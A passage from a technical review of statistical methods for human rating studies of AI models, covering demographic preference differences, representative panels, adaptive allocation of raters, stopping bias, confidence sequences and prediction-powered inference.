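The evidence on age is better. The strata are of similar size, so noise alone should affect all three characteristics about equally, yet the shift for age is roughly twice the other two. However, the analysis estimates $\tau$ separately for each characteristic, so if the age groups look different, it shrinks their adjustments less and leaves more noise in them. The age differences are probably real, but their size is uncertain. They may also be smaller than they appear from the ranks, since a shift of 2.8 places is only about 4 points of win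 rate in the evenly spread example. The best check would be to shuffle the age labels among participants, refit the model and recalculate the shifts many times, much as the GRASP test does.

### Other limits of HUMAINE

The model has no terms for intersections, so it can't represent a preference specific to, say, older Black participants. Petrova and colleagues looked for interactions in how often people chose a tie, and report that they account for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. Much of this could be noise. The largest deviation, 8.5 points, is in the UK table of politics by ethnicity, where Black supporters of Reform UK supplied 26 observations, few enough to give their tie rate a standard error of about 6 points. In the US, no deviation exceeded 2 points, and cells with a few hundred observations have standard errors of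 1 to 2 points. Tie rates also measure indecision, so two groups can have the same tie rate and prefer different models.

The published equations have no term for individual raters either, although participants could return. A rater's strictness doesn't matter when they compare two models, but a personal taste for long answers, for instance, would carry over from one comparison to the next. The omission probably matters little, because the dataset's 119,890 judgments on five questions amount to about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per participant.

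The choice of participants and topics is a greater concern. The results cover two countries, and the participants in each stratum are people who do paid studies on Prolific. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things. All three authors work for Prolific, which benefits if AI developers decide they need demographically balanced panels. This is a reason to want independent checks, which the public dataset makes possible.

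*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a later version of the data by ethnicity and politics, but not by age. It found that groups often preferred opposite models in the same pair. The smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on 105 pairs of models, about 13 per pair. If a group prefers one model by 55% to 45%, most of its 13 votes will favor the other model about 36% of the time, so many of these reversals may be due to chance. Some of the disagreement seems to be real, because choosing a mix of models to suit the worst-served group improved that group's results on votes that weren't used to choose the mix. The paper also uses a made-up example to show that a small change in group weights can change which mix is best, so errors in the population shares can affect the winner as well as the scores.

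### Selecting a representative panel from existing raters

Someone who already has a large, unbalanced dataset can either weight everyone or pick out a balanced subset. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared the two as ways to train AI models on PRISM, using 1,394 of its raters. They used sortition, a lottery procedure borrowed from organizers of citizens' assemblies. The lottery draws from panels of 145 raters that match US totals for seven characteristics to within a tenth of each target, and it maximizes the smallest chance any rater has of being selected. One version of the training used a single panel drawn this way, and another used all the raters, weighted by their chance of selection.

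By Kish's measure, weighting everyone estimates a population share at least as precisely as using the panel. The selection probabilities add up to 145 and none exceeds 1, so their squares add up to at most 145. The effective sample size is therefore at least 145² / 145 = 145, the size of the panel.

In training, the single panel did better. An AI judge compared the models' answers, using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. It preferred the panel-trained model to one trained on all raters without weights 62% of the time, but preferred the model trained with weights to that same unweighted model only 52% of the time. This is puzzling if representativeness is the cause, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the panel objective averaged over the lottery. The panel may have done better because every model got the same number of training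 steps, so each of the panel's 5,737 comparisons was repeated about ten times as often as each of the full set's 57,750. Shorter training narrowed the gaps without changing the models' ranking. The result could also be luck, since they drew only one panel.

Only 56 of the 145 people on that panel were in the PRISM study's US sample. The rest were mainly from Britain and other countries outside the US. Matching the panel to American totals for age, religion and education does not make their opinions representative of Americans' opinions.

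## Giving more raters to the items and groups that need them

Giving every item the same number of raters is wasteful if some items are harder to measure than others. Measuring a 90/10 split of opinion to within 10 points takes 35 raters, while a 50/50 split takes 97. Researchers don't know in advance which items will be harder, but they can collect ratings in stages and use the early answers to decide where to assign later raters.

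### Two ways to divide 100 ratings

A convenient measure of an item's difficulty is

$$c_i=\sum_j p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}),$$

the sum of the variances of its answers. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 for a 50/50 split. With $K_i$ raters, the expected squared distance between the panel's shares and the true ones is $c_i/K_i$.

Suppose a researcher has $T$ ratings to divide among $N$ items and wants to make the largest error as small as possible. If one item had a larger error than the others, moving a rating to it would help, so the best split makes all the errors equal. That requires $K_i$ to be proportional to $c_i$.

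A researcher who wants the smallest average error needs a different split. One more rating reduces an item's error by about $c_i/K_i^2$. At the best split, this reduction is the same for every item, because otherwise moving a rating from one item to another would lower the average error. $K_i$ must therefore be proportional to $\sqrt{c_i}$. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

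The table divides 100 ratings between a 50/50 item ($c=0.5$) and a 90/10 item ($c=0.18$).

| Rule | Raters, 50/50 item | Raters, 90/10 item | Squared error, 50/50 item | Squared error, 90/10 item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal panels | 50 | 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.0068 |
| Proportional to $c$ | 74 | 26 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 |
| Proportional to $\sqrt c$ | 62 | 38 | 0.0080 | 0.0048 | 0.0064 |

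Equalizing the errors reduces the worst one by a third. It never changes the average, which is $\sum_i c_i/T$ for equal panels too. The margin of error improves from 13.9 points to 11.4 for the 50/50 item and worsens from 8.3 to 11.4 for the 90/10 item. Neyman allocation reduces the average error by 6%, the same reduction that six extra ratings would give.

### When the gain is worth having

*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) gives the total error as $N\sum_i c_i/T$ for equal panels and $(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i})^2/T$ for Neyman allocation. The proportion saved by Neyman allocation is therefore the variance of $\sqrt{c_i}$ across items divided by the mean of $c_i$. So the saving is large only if $c_i$ varies a lot between items, as it does when raters are nearly unanimous on most items but not on a few.

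Suppose 90 of 100 replies have 2% dissent, the other ten split the population evenly, and the budget is 2,000 ratings. With 20 raters per reply, the margin of error for a divided reply is 22 points. Neyman allocation gives each divided reply 57 raters and each of the others 16, which reduces the average squared error by 27%. Equalizing the errors across replies instead gives each divided reply 117 raters and each of the others nine, which reduces the margin for a divided reply to 9 points.

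Neyman allocation may help much less with safety datasets. In the distribution that Pandita and colleagues fitted to DICES, nearly all the conversations are disputed. The average $c$ is 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so Neyman allocation would reduce the average error by only 1% or 2%. But the DICES conversations were meant to provoke the chatbot, so a sample of everyday ones would probably contain more easy items.

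Unequal quotas also help little when a study compares two groups on one item. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) shows that even with perfect knowledge of both variances, such quotas can at most halve the variance of the difference between the two averages, and only if one group is practically unanimous. For groups with shares of 50% and 90%, the reduction is the same 6% as in the example, so equal quotas are fine.

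### Learning which items are difficult

These calculations assume that the researcher knows $c_i$. A researcher who doesn't can estimate $c_i$ from a small pilot and use the rest of the budget to approach Neyman's proportions, but with a very small pilot this can be much worse than not adjusting the allocation at all.

If a researcher starts with a pilot of five ratings on each of the same two items, all five raters of the 90/10 item agree 59% of the time. When they do, the item's estimated $c$ is zero, and it gets no more ratings unless the other item looks unanimous too. The 50/50 item looks unanimous in 6% of pilots, and if it gets no more ratings, the researcher will report a share of 0% or 100%. Averaged over all possible pilots, the squared error is 2.4 times what 50 ratings on each item would give.

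The researcher can avoid relying too heavily on early agreement by adding one imaginary vote for each answer before estimating $c$. The same pilot then reduces the average error by about 2.5% compared with equal panels, less than half of the 6% reduction available to someone who knows the true values. Lin and colleagues analyze designs that follow an equal pilot with adaptive allocation, and find that they can beat equal panels at modest sample sizes if the variances differ and the pilot is informative enough.

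Pooling gives better imaginary votes. In the DICES model, when a conversation's first five raters all vote "safe", its expected $c$ falls only from 0.49 to 0.38. By Neyman's rule, that conversation should still get nearly 90% as many raters as one with no ratings yet.

### Optimistic tracking

Shekhar and colleagues solve the same problem by giving each item the benefit of the doubt. Their algorithm aims to equalize the errors and doesn't need a separate pilot:

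1. Collect one rating on every item.
2. Estimate each item's difficulty, $\hat c_i$, from its shares so far.
3. Add a bonus that shrinks as the item gets more ratings:
$$u_i=\hat c_i+\sqrt{\frac{27\log(1/\delta_t)}{K_i}}.$$
Here $\delta_t$ is a tiny error probability that gets smaller as the total number of ratings, $t$, grows. The true $c_i$ is almost certainly below $u_i$.
4. Give the next rating to the item with the largest $u_i/K_i$, which is the largest error that the data still allow.
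5. Update the estimates and repeat until the budget runs out.

An item with five agreeing votes has a low $\hat c_i$ but a large bonus, so it soon gets another rating. If the votes agreed by chance, the new ratings will show it.

Shekhar and colleagues measure performance by regret, the algorithm's largest expected error minus the largest error under the ideal split. For squared distance, regret shrinks as $T^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the rating budget. The error itself shrinks as $1/T$, so quadrupling the budget roughly halves the ratio of regret to error. The algorithm's split typically differs from the ideal one by on the order of $\sqrt T$ ratings, and they prove that no adaptive method can do better in the hardest cases.

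These guarantees are for budgets far larger than those of most rater studies. With two items, two answers and 100 ratings, the bonus for an item with 50 ratings is about 3.5, although $c$ cannot exceed 0.5. The bonus would be much larger than the estimates, so the algorithm would divide the ratings almost equally. Shekhar and colleagues' experiments used 5,000 samples for two distributions with ten possible answers each. One distribution was uniform, and the other put 10% to 90% of the probability on a single answer.

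In the plotted cases, where that answer had 50% or 90%, the algorithm beat equal allocation. A greedy version without the bonus did about as well at 50% but clearly worse at 90%. A study with 50 or 100 ratings per item would need a much smaller bonus, or the pooled estimates from the previous example.

### The measure of error can reverse the split

The best split also depends on how the researcher measures error. The table shows how the same 100 ratings would be split to equalize the errors under four of the measures that Shekhar and colleagues analyze.

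| Measure of error | Raters proportional to | 50/50 item | 90/10 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$ | 74 | 26 |
| Total variation distance | $\left(\sum_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}\right)^2$ | 74 | 26 |
| KL divergence of the panel from the truth | nearly equal | 50 | 50 |
| Separation distance | $\left(\sum_j\sqrt{(1-p_j)/p_j}\right)^2$ | 26 | 74 |

Squared distance and total variation distance give the same split of raters across items when there are two answers, but not when there are more. An item with three equally common answers gets 1.33 times as many raters as a 50/50 item under squared distance, and twice as many under total variation distance.

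For KL divergence, the expected error is about $(m-1)/(2K)$ regardless of how opinion is divided, where $m$ is the number of possible answers. Adaptive allocation therefore has almost nothing to improve, and in the experiments it did no better than equal panels. For total variation distance, the regret shrinks as $T^{-3/4}$, which is slower than for squared distance but faster than the error itself, which shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$.

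Separation distance is the largest proportion by which a panel underestimates any answer's share. Estimating a 10% share as 5% counts as much as estimating a 50% share as 25%, so an item split 90/10 needs more raters than one split 50/50. Where to add raters therefore depends on whether the developer wants absolute or relative precision. A developer who worries about rare but serious objections should not automatically send most raters to the evenly divided items.

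### Items by groups

If a study has to estimate each group's answers to each item, the same rules apply to every combination of item and group, with $c_{ig}$ calculated from that group's shares. The number of raters a group needs depends on how much its members disagree with each other, not on how much the group differs from other groups. For the Black and White raters of the lynching-tree conversation (70% and 36% "unsafe"), $c$ is 0.42 and 0.46 if "safe" and "unsure" count as one answer, so the error-equalizing rule would divide 100 raters into 48 Black and 52 White raters. On a conversation that 95% of each group considers safe, $c$ is below 0.1 for both groups. In these examples, nearly all the reduction in raters comes from moving them between items, not between groups.

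Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, connect the two allocation rules with a single number $q$. They minimize

$$\left(\sum_g (c_g/K_g)^q\right)^{1/q},$$

which is the total error when $q$ is 1 and approaches the worst error as $q$ grows. Setting the marginal gains equal makes $K_g$ proportional to $c_g^{\,q/(q+1)}$. With $q=2$, the two-item example gives 66 and 34 raters. This reduces the average error by 5% and the worst error by 25%, which is a good compromise.

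Their algorithm, Variance-UCB, also adds a bonus to each estimated variance. They reduced the constants in earlier guarantees by several orders of magnitude, but the bounds are still loose for rater studies. With five groups, 10,000 ratings and normally distributed answers, the leading term allows an average error about 20% above the ideal. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee alone isn't enough to justify adapting for a 6% gain.

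The rule also changes if the study's purpose is to estimate one population share. $K_g$ should then be proportional to $w_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$, where $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. With the example population of 70% White, 10% Black and 20% everyone else, the 104 raters of the lynching-tree conversation would be 73 White, 10 Black and 21 others. This sample is almost proportional to the population and is poor for comparing groups. Prices matter too. If raters from one group cost four times as much as others, minimizing the average error on a fixed budget means recruiting half as many of them as Neyman's rule would otherwise suggest.

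The need for initial ratings limits how finely a study can adapt. With 350 items and five groups, there are 1,750 combinations, so starting with five ratings on each would take 8,750 ratings. Also, if a panel has 23 Black raters, even a difficult item can't get more than 23 opinions from that group unless the researcher can recruit more people while the study is running.

### Predicting where ratings will help

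Some methods try to avoid collecting an initial round of ratings by predicting disagreement before anyone rates an item. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict the variance of ratings from the text alone. The best rank correlations between predicted and observed variance were 0.31 for toxic comments, 0.39 for offensive ones and 0.45 for hate speech. The observed variances were noisy because they came from only about 4 to 11 ratings per item, so the correlations with the true variances are probably higher.

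Their models were least reliable where allocation matters most. Zhang and Çöltekin measured how far raters split into opposite camps, and the models often underestimated the opposition on the most polarized items. A plan based only on such predictions would give too few raters to exactly those items. (Other methods use an AI model's errors or uncertainty about human answers to decide where to ask people, as in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026).)

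*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, the October 2026 study of emotion labels, tested several allocation rules on recorded conversations in which three annotators had labeled the emotion in each utterance. The researchers revealed some of these labels and predicted how the annotators would label the next utterance. They scored each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual labels.

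With budgets averaging 0.5 to 2.5 labels per utterance, one study compared spreading labels evenly with concentrating them, so that some utterances got all three labels and the rest got none. The even spread did better in every comparison. Its advantage was largest at or near one label per utterance, where it was 0.34 log units in the IEMOCAP collection and 0.25 in M3ED, but only 0.04 in EmoWOZ. This is strong evidence against concentrating labels blindly, but the study did not test giving more labels to difficult items, because it did not choose which utterances to label by difficulty.

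A second experiment tried to identify the utterances that needed more labels. A regression model predicted how much each further label would help, using only information available before anyone labeled the utterance, and a greedy rule gave each label to the utterance with the largest predicted gain. This method beat spreading labels evenly in 10 of 15 comparisons, and all 10 were in IEMOCAP and M3ED. At one label per utterance, it raised the typical probability of the actual labels by about 10% in IEMOCAP and 13% in M3ED. In EmoWOZ it did worse than the even spread at every budget, and significantly worse at one label per utterance, because the information it used hardly predicted which utterances needed more labels.

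Simpler rules based on the uncertainty of the predicted label brought almost no benefit, and two of them worsened the results for M3ED. The researchers recommend using existing data to check whether adaptive allocation would help before building it. Their panels had only three annotators, so the results are of little help in choosing between 20 raters and 100.

### Choosing raters as well as items

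In active learning, a model in training selects the examples people should label next. Some recent versions also select who labels them. These methods aim to train a good model, not to estimate a group's shares with a stated margin of error, though their results can look like a low-cost way to measure disagreement.

*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first picks an item and then picks one of the people available to label it. One rule picks the person who has most often given the rarest label so far. Another picks the person whose earlier items were least like the new one, and a third picks the person whose labeling history is least like other people's. Van der Meer and colleagues simulated these rules on existing data, including 990 DICES conversations with about 73 ratings each.

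On DICES, the best version needed 38% fewer ratings than training on all of them, and its predictions were slightly closer to the human distributions. Picking raters at random needed 37% fewer and predicted the distributions almost as accurately, but was worse at predicting majority labels. So nearly all of the reduction came from collecting ratings one at a time instead of all at once for each item. On two other datasets, which had three or four labels per item, choosing raters made little difference.

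The rules designed to find minority views also distorted the amount of disagreement. Late in the simulation, ratings collected at random showed about the right level of disagreement for 64% of conversations. Ratings from the rule that picks people with unusual histories did so for 17%, mostly because they showed too much disagreement. Such a rule can help a model learn minority views, but an analyst can't treat the people it picks as a random sample of a group.

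In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and used the model's uncertainty to choose what to label. On two hate speech datasets, using about 30% of the labels came close to the results of training on all of them. In one comparison, the model scored 52.3 at predicting the majority label, compared with 55.8 when trained on all the labels. On tweets about Brexit, where six people had labeled every tweet, random selection was slightly better than their recommended rule at estimating how much people disagreed. Wang and Plank note that the uncertainty the model learns from one set of annotators may not match another set.

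*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) is a method for deciding whether to relabel an old item or label a new one when the goal is to find the single correct label. It assigns less value to another label for an item on which many people already disagree heavily. But those items often need the most raters when the goal is to estimate the response distribution.

### Bias from stopping early

Letting early answers determine the number of raters can bias the estimates as well as make them noisier. Suppose 20% of a population would call a reply unsafe. The researcher asks five people, stops if they all agree, and otherwise continues to 25. About a third of such replies stop at five raters, nearly all with an estimate of 0%. The rest average 22%, so the overall average is 14.8% instead of 20%. Starting with ten raters instead of five raises the overall average to 18.7%.

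The direction of the bias depends on the rule. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that taking more samples where the results so far are high biases averages downward. Stopping when a result is high, or reporting the highest of several, biases them upward. A study that does all three can be biased in either direction. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the averages still converge to the true values. An average converges only if its item keeps getting more samples, so an item that the rule stops sampling keeps its error.

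The simplest protection is to set the quotas from the pilot and estimate the shares only from later raters. Ordinary confidence intervals then work, because the later answers had no influence on the number of raters. Every item needs some new raters, including items that looked unanimous in the pilot. If five of an item's 25 ratings come from the pilot, discarding them widens its margin of error by 12%.

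Deciding when to stop by watching the results, known as optional stopping, also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that these intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, and the researcher checks for a significant majority after every ten raters, up to 100. Each check is another chance of a false positive, so 15% to 20% of such studies will find a majority that doesn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

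A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stronger guarantee. If $C_K$ is the interval after $K$ raters, the two guarantees are

$$\text{ordinary: } P(p\in C_K)\ge 0.95 \text{ for each } K,\qquad \text{sequence: } P(p\in C_K \text{ for all } K)\ge 0.95.$$

A confidence sequence covers all sample sizes at once, so it remains valid at whatever size an allocation rule produces or a researcher decides to stop at. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs versions that hold exactly for samples of any size and under any stopping rule. Each new rater still has to be a random member of the group, so a confidence sequence can't correct for choosing people because their opinions are unusual.

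The price of this freedom is width. A common large-sample version has a margin of

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(K\rho^2+1)}{K^2\rho^2}\,\log\frac{\sqrt{K\rho^2+1}}{0.05}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of one answer and $\rho$ determines the sample size at which the sequence is narrowest relative to an ordinary interval. With $\rho^2=0.088$, which suits panels of about 100, the margin for a 50/50 item after 100 raters is 15.2 points, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary interval. Reaching 10 points takes about 240 raters instead of 97. For a 90/10 item it takes 83. A researcher who knows nothing in advance would plan 97 raters for every item, so stopping each one as soon as its margin reaches 10 points saves raters only where fewer than about 12% of people disagree with the majority.

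## Using model predictions to reduce the number of human ratings

An AI model can cheaply predict how people would rate thousands of chatbot replies. The average prediction has almost no sampling error, but it can be far from the average human rating, and making more predictions won't reveal the gap. A random sample of human ratings can be used to estimate the gap and correct for it.

### Correcting the predictions

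Suppose a developer wants to know how often women would call a chatbot's replies unsafe, averaged over 10,000 conversations. A model predicts the share of women who would say "unsafe" for each conversation, and its predictions average 30%. The developer picks 200 of the conversations at random and asks a different woman to rate each one. Of these women, 41% answer "unsafe", while the model's predictions for the same 200 conversations average 33%. The predictions are about 8 points too low, so the developer adds 8 points to the 30% average and gets a corrected estimate of 38%. This is lower than 41% because the model's predictions are higher on average for the sampled conversations than for all 10,000.

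Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. With human ratings $y_j$ for a random sample $S$ of $n$ cases, and predictions $f_i$ for all $N$ cases, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j\in S}\left(y_j-\lambda f_j\right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the example, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased.

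If $N$ is much larger than $n$, nearly all the chance error comes from the second term, and the variance is

$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_y^2-2\lambda r\,\sigma_y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between prediction and rating. This is smallest at $\lambda=r\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, which leaves $\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)/n$. The human sample is therefore worth at most $n/(1-r^2)$ ratings.

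| Correlation between prediction and rating | What 100 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

If model predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, using them reduces a margin of error of 9.8 points to 7.8. The gain is smaller if there are few unrated cases. With 100 rated cases out of 500, the same correlation makes the 100 ratings as precise as 140 ratings without predictions.

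Analysts can weaken the correlation between a model's predictions and human ratings if they keep only the model's top answer. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 20% for one reply and 45% for another, its top answer is "safe" for both, and the difference between the replies is lost. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examines how keeping only the top answer affects efficiency.

### Predictions replace items, not raters

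High correlations with individual ratings are hard to reach when people disagree. In the distribution that Pandita and colleagues fitted to DICES, differences between conversations make up only 10% of the variance of a single "unsafe or not" rating. A model that exactly predicted the true share of "unsafe" ratings for every conversation would have a correlation of 0.32 with individual ratings, so 100 ratings combined with its predictions would be as informative as 111 ratings alone. For the toxicity data, where opinion varies more from comment to comment, they would be as informative as 137.

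Predictions remove the error from the choice of items but not from the choice of raters. They help more when each item has several ratings, because item differences then make up more of the remaining error. With nine ratings per DICES conversation, perfect predictions would double the value of the human sample. But if the same 20 people rate every item, their average strictness still affects the estimate, however good the model is.

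For a single item, the correction doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed. The model makes one prediction for the whole group, so adding and subtracting it leaves the share from the human ratings unchanged. The prediction can still serve as the prior mean in a Bayesian model, but the estimate then depends partly on how much the analyst trusts the prediction.

### Groups that the model predicts badly

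A model can predict the average person's ratings well but a minority's badly. If the correlation between predictions and ratings is 0.6 for the majority but 0.2 for a smaller group, 100 ratings from the smaller group combined with predictions are only as informative as 104 ratings alone. Using the majority's $\lambda$ for both groups makes the smaller group's estimate less precise. If predictions and ratings have equal variance, that $\lambda$ is 0.6, and the smaller group's 100 ratings become only as informative as 89, which is worse than ignoring the model.

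The correction for a group also has to be estimated from that group's own ratings. Suppose the model is right on average for 90% of raters and 20 points too low for the other 10%. The average correction over everyone is 2 points, which leaves the smaller group's estimate 18 points too low. With enough ratings from that group, the analyst can remove this constant bias entirely. But the predictions don't reduce the number of human ratings needed unless they track which items the group objects to.

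### Perspective-driven inference

One response is to collect more human ratings from the groups that the model predicts worst. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, call their version perspective-driven inference. It estimates the average rating in each demographic group as follows:

1. Get a language model's rating for every case, where a case is one text paired with one annotator.
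2. Collect human ratings for a random set of cases (the burn-in phase).
3. Train a second model to predict the language model's squared error from the annotator's demographics.
4. Collect further ratings in batches, with probabilities proportional to the predicted error, and update the error model after each batch. A small random component ensures that every case has some chance of selection.
5. Weight each case by the inverse of its selection probability, apply the correction within each group, and resample the data to get confidence intervals.

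This rule shifts more ratings to the groups with large errors than Neyman allocation would, because Neyman allocation uses the square root of the predicted squared error.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 existing ratings of how polite emails are, 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments are, and 999 of sarcasm. GPT-5.2 predicted the politeness and offensiveness ratings, and gpt-oss-120b predicted the sarcasm ratings. In each trial, the researchers revealed 200 human ratings, half of them in the burn-in phase. The table compares the method with the same kind of correction applied to a purely random sample. Coverage is the percentage of 20 trials in which the 95% interval contained the group's average over all its ratings.

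| Task and group | Ratings: random | Ratings: adaptive | Coverage: random | Coverage: adaptive | Error: random | Error: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, 18–34 | 106.8 | 105.0 | 100% | 90% | 2.9 points | 5.5 |
| Politeness, 35–49 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 100% | 95% | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Politeness, 50+ | 9.2 | 12.2 | 85% | 95% | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Offensiveness, 18–34 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 100% | 95% | 2.4 | 7.3 |
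| Offensiveness, 35–49 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 95% | 95% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Offensiveness, 50+ | 21.6 | 25.8 | 90% | 95% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Sarcasm, White | 149.9 | 141.5 | 90% | 100% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Sarcasm, Black | 22.9 | 31.7 | 95% | 100% | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Sarcasm, Asian | 13.9 | 13.0 | 85% | 95% | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Sarcasm, mixed | 9.1 | 8.3 | 75% | 95% | 14.3 | 14.3 |

The method helped the groups it targeted only slightly. For people over 50 in the politeness task, it collected three more ratings and reduced the error by 18%, but three more ratings should reduce the error by about 13% anyway. A quota fixed in advance could have given this group 30 ratings.

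Estimates for other groups became much less accurate. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error for offensiveness tripled although the group lost only two ratings, so the extra error probably comes from the unequal weights. Averaged over the groups in the table, random sampling had the smaller error in all three tasks. Mehrotra and colleagues present their method as a way to improve estimates for particular groups rather than overall.

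The coverage figures are rough because they come from only 20 trials. Intervals with true coverage of 95% would show coverage of 85% or lower about 8% of the time, so the shortfall for older politeness raters may be due to chance. The 75% for mixed-ethnicity raters is much harder to explain by chance. Mehrotra and colleagues do not report the widths of the intervals, so it isn't clear how much of the better coverage comes from wider intervals.

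The smallest groups also had uncertain targets. Only about 46 of the politeness ratings came from people over 50. If the true share in the wider population were 50%, an estimate based on all 46 ratings would still have a margin of error of about 14 points.

Adaptive sampling can't help if the model's errors are equally large for every group. Mehrotra and colleagues found no clear group differences in error on two further datasets, on irony and on hate speech about Brexit, and did not run the method on them. They recommend checking the burn-in ratings for such differences before adapting the sampling. This check can mislead, because error can be high either when the language model gets a group's views wrong or when the group's members disagree with each other, and the error model can't separate the two. More ratings help in both cases, but a better language model would help only in the first.

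### OPAL and comparisons between two groups

The best allocation for two separate averages may not be best for comparing them. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, design the allocation for the comparison itself. Their main example is the odds ratio. A group's odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The variance of its logarithm is approximately

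$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_1)}{p_1^2(1-p_1)^2}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_2)}{p_2^2(1-p_2)^2},$$

so an error in a share near 0% or 100% matters more than the same error near 50%.

OPAL uses the model's uncertainty about each case to set the probability that a human labels it. It chooses a smooth curve relating uncertainty to this probability that minimizes the estimated variance of the odds ratio within the labeling budget. The smoothing prevents a few bad uncertainty scores from distorting the sample. OPAL then corrects the predictions with the human labels, using inverse-probability weights and a tuned $\lambda$.

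Ma and Candès tested OPAL on chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, to compare how common an enlarged heart was above and below age 40. With labels for 10% to 20% of the patients, OPAL was as precise as random sampling without predictions would be with nearly three times as many labels. It also outperformed both random sampling with predictions and sampling in proportion to uncertainty. Its intervals met the 90% coverage target over 500 trials.

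Part of this gain probably comes from the group sizes. Only 21% of the patients were under 40. Of these younger patients, 14% had an enlarged heart, compared with 38% of the older ones. With these shares, splitting the labels equally between the age groups would estimate the odds ratio about as precisely as 1.8 times as many randomly chosen labels, even without predictions. The best split for the odds ratio would be 58% younger patients and 42% older ones. For a difference in percentage points, it would be 42% younger and 58% older.

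Model predictions would probably save fewer human ratings for opinions than for medical diagnoses. A patient either has a condition or doesn't, so a good model can predict most of the doctors' labels. Two people can disagree about a chatbot reply without either being mistaken, so people's ratings would still vary even if the model predicted the group's split exactly.

### Using predictions to choose the sample

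Predictions can also help choose which items people rate. A researcher can sort items into bins by predicted score, sample from each bin in proportion to its size, and then average the bins' mean human ratings, weighted by bin size. This keeps the sample from containing too many items with high predictions by chance, which is much of what the correction otherwise fixes after the ratings are collected.

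*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* measures the gain from sampling by changing which items get human labels while keeping the estimator the same, and the gain from estimation by applying different estimators to the same labels. It uses three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems for which people had already judged every answer, and reveals each judgment only when a procedure selects its item.

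With ten score bins and labels for a quarter of the items, most of the reduction in error came from sampling by bin. On the preference data, sampling without bins gave a squared error 7% to 62% higher. After binning, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from the complete human labels, reduced the error by only 1% to 5% in any collection or system. Without bins, corrections reduced the error by 4% to 38% on the preference data. Binning and correction mostly use the same information, so using both reduces the error by less than the sum of their separate reductions.

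Giving more labels to bins with uncertain automatic scores was riskier. It halved the squared error for one question-answering system but raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the scores in the top bin were close to 1, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of its answers.

### When a paid pilot repays its cost

A pilot could reveal such overconfidence, but it would use part of the labeling budget. The study used 50 of the 250 labels for each question-answering system in a pilot, then used the results to set quotas for the other 200. The table compares these quotas with quotas based only on the automatic scores. Every procedure included the same pilot and averaged all the labels in each bin.

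| Final quotas | Systems with lower error than score-based quotas | Median squared error relative to score-based quotas | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on scores | – | 1.00 | 94–95% |
| Learned from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 1.10 | 75–91% |
| Halfway between learned and equal sampling rates | 8 of 19 | 1.02 | 92–94% |
| Halfway between learned and score-based | 17 of 19 | 0.93 | 88–94% |

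The pilot helped only when the researchers moved its noisy quotas halfway towards the score-based ones. On the preference data, these adjusted quotas beat the score-based ones in only one of eight configurations. In a preference task that compared human support for GPT-4 models against two groups of opponents, quotas learned from the pilot increased the squared error by 9% or 60%, depending on the AI judge, compared with proportional sampling without a pilot.

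Coverage was low for two reasons. Pilot results affect how many more labels a bin gets, which biases the simple average. The variance estimates were also unstable. An alternative estimator avoids this bias, but its typical variance estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, and its coverage was 85% to 93%.

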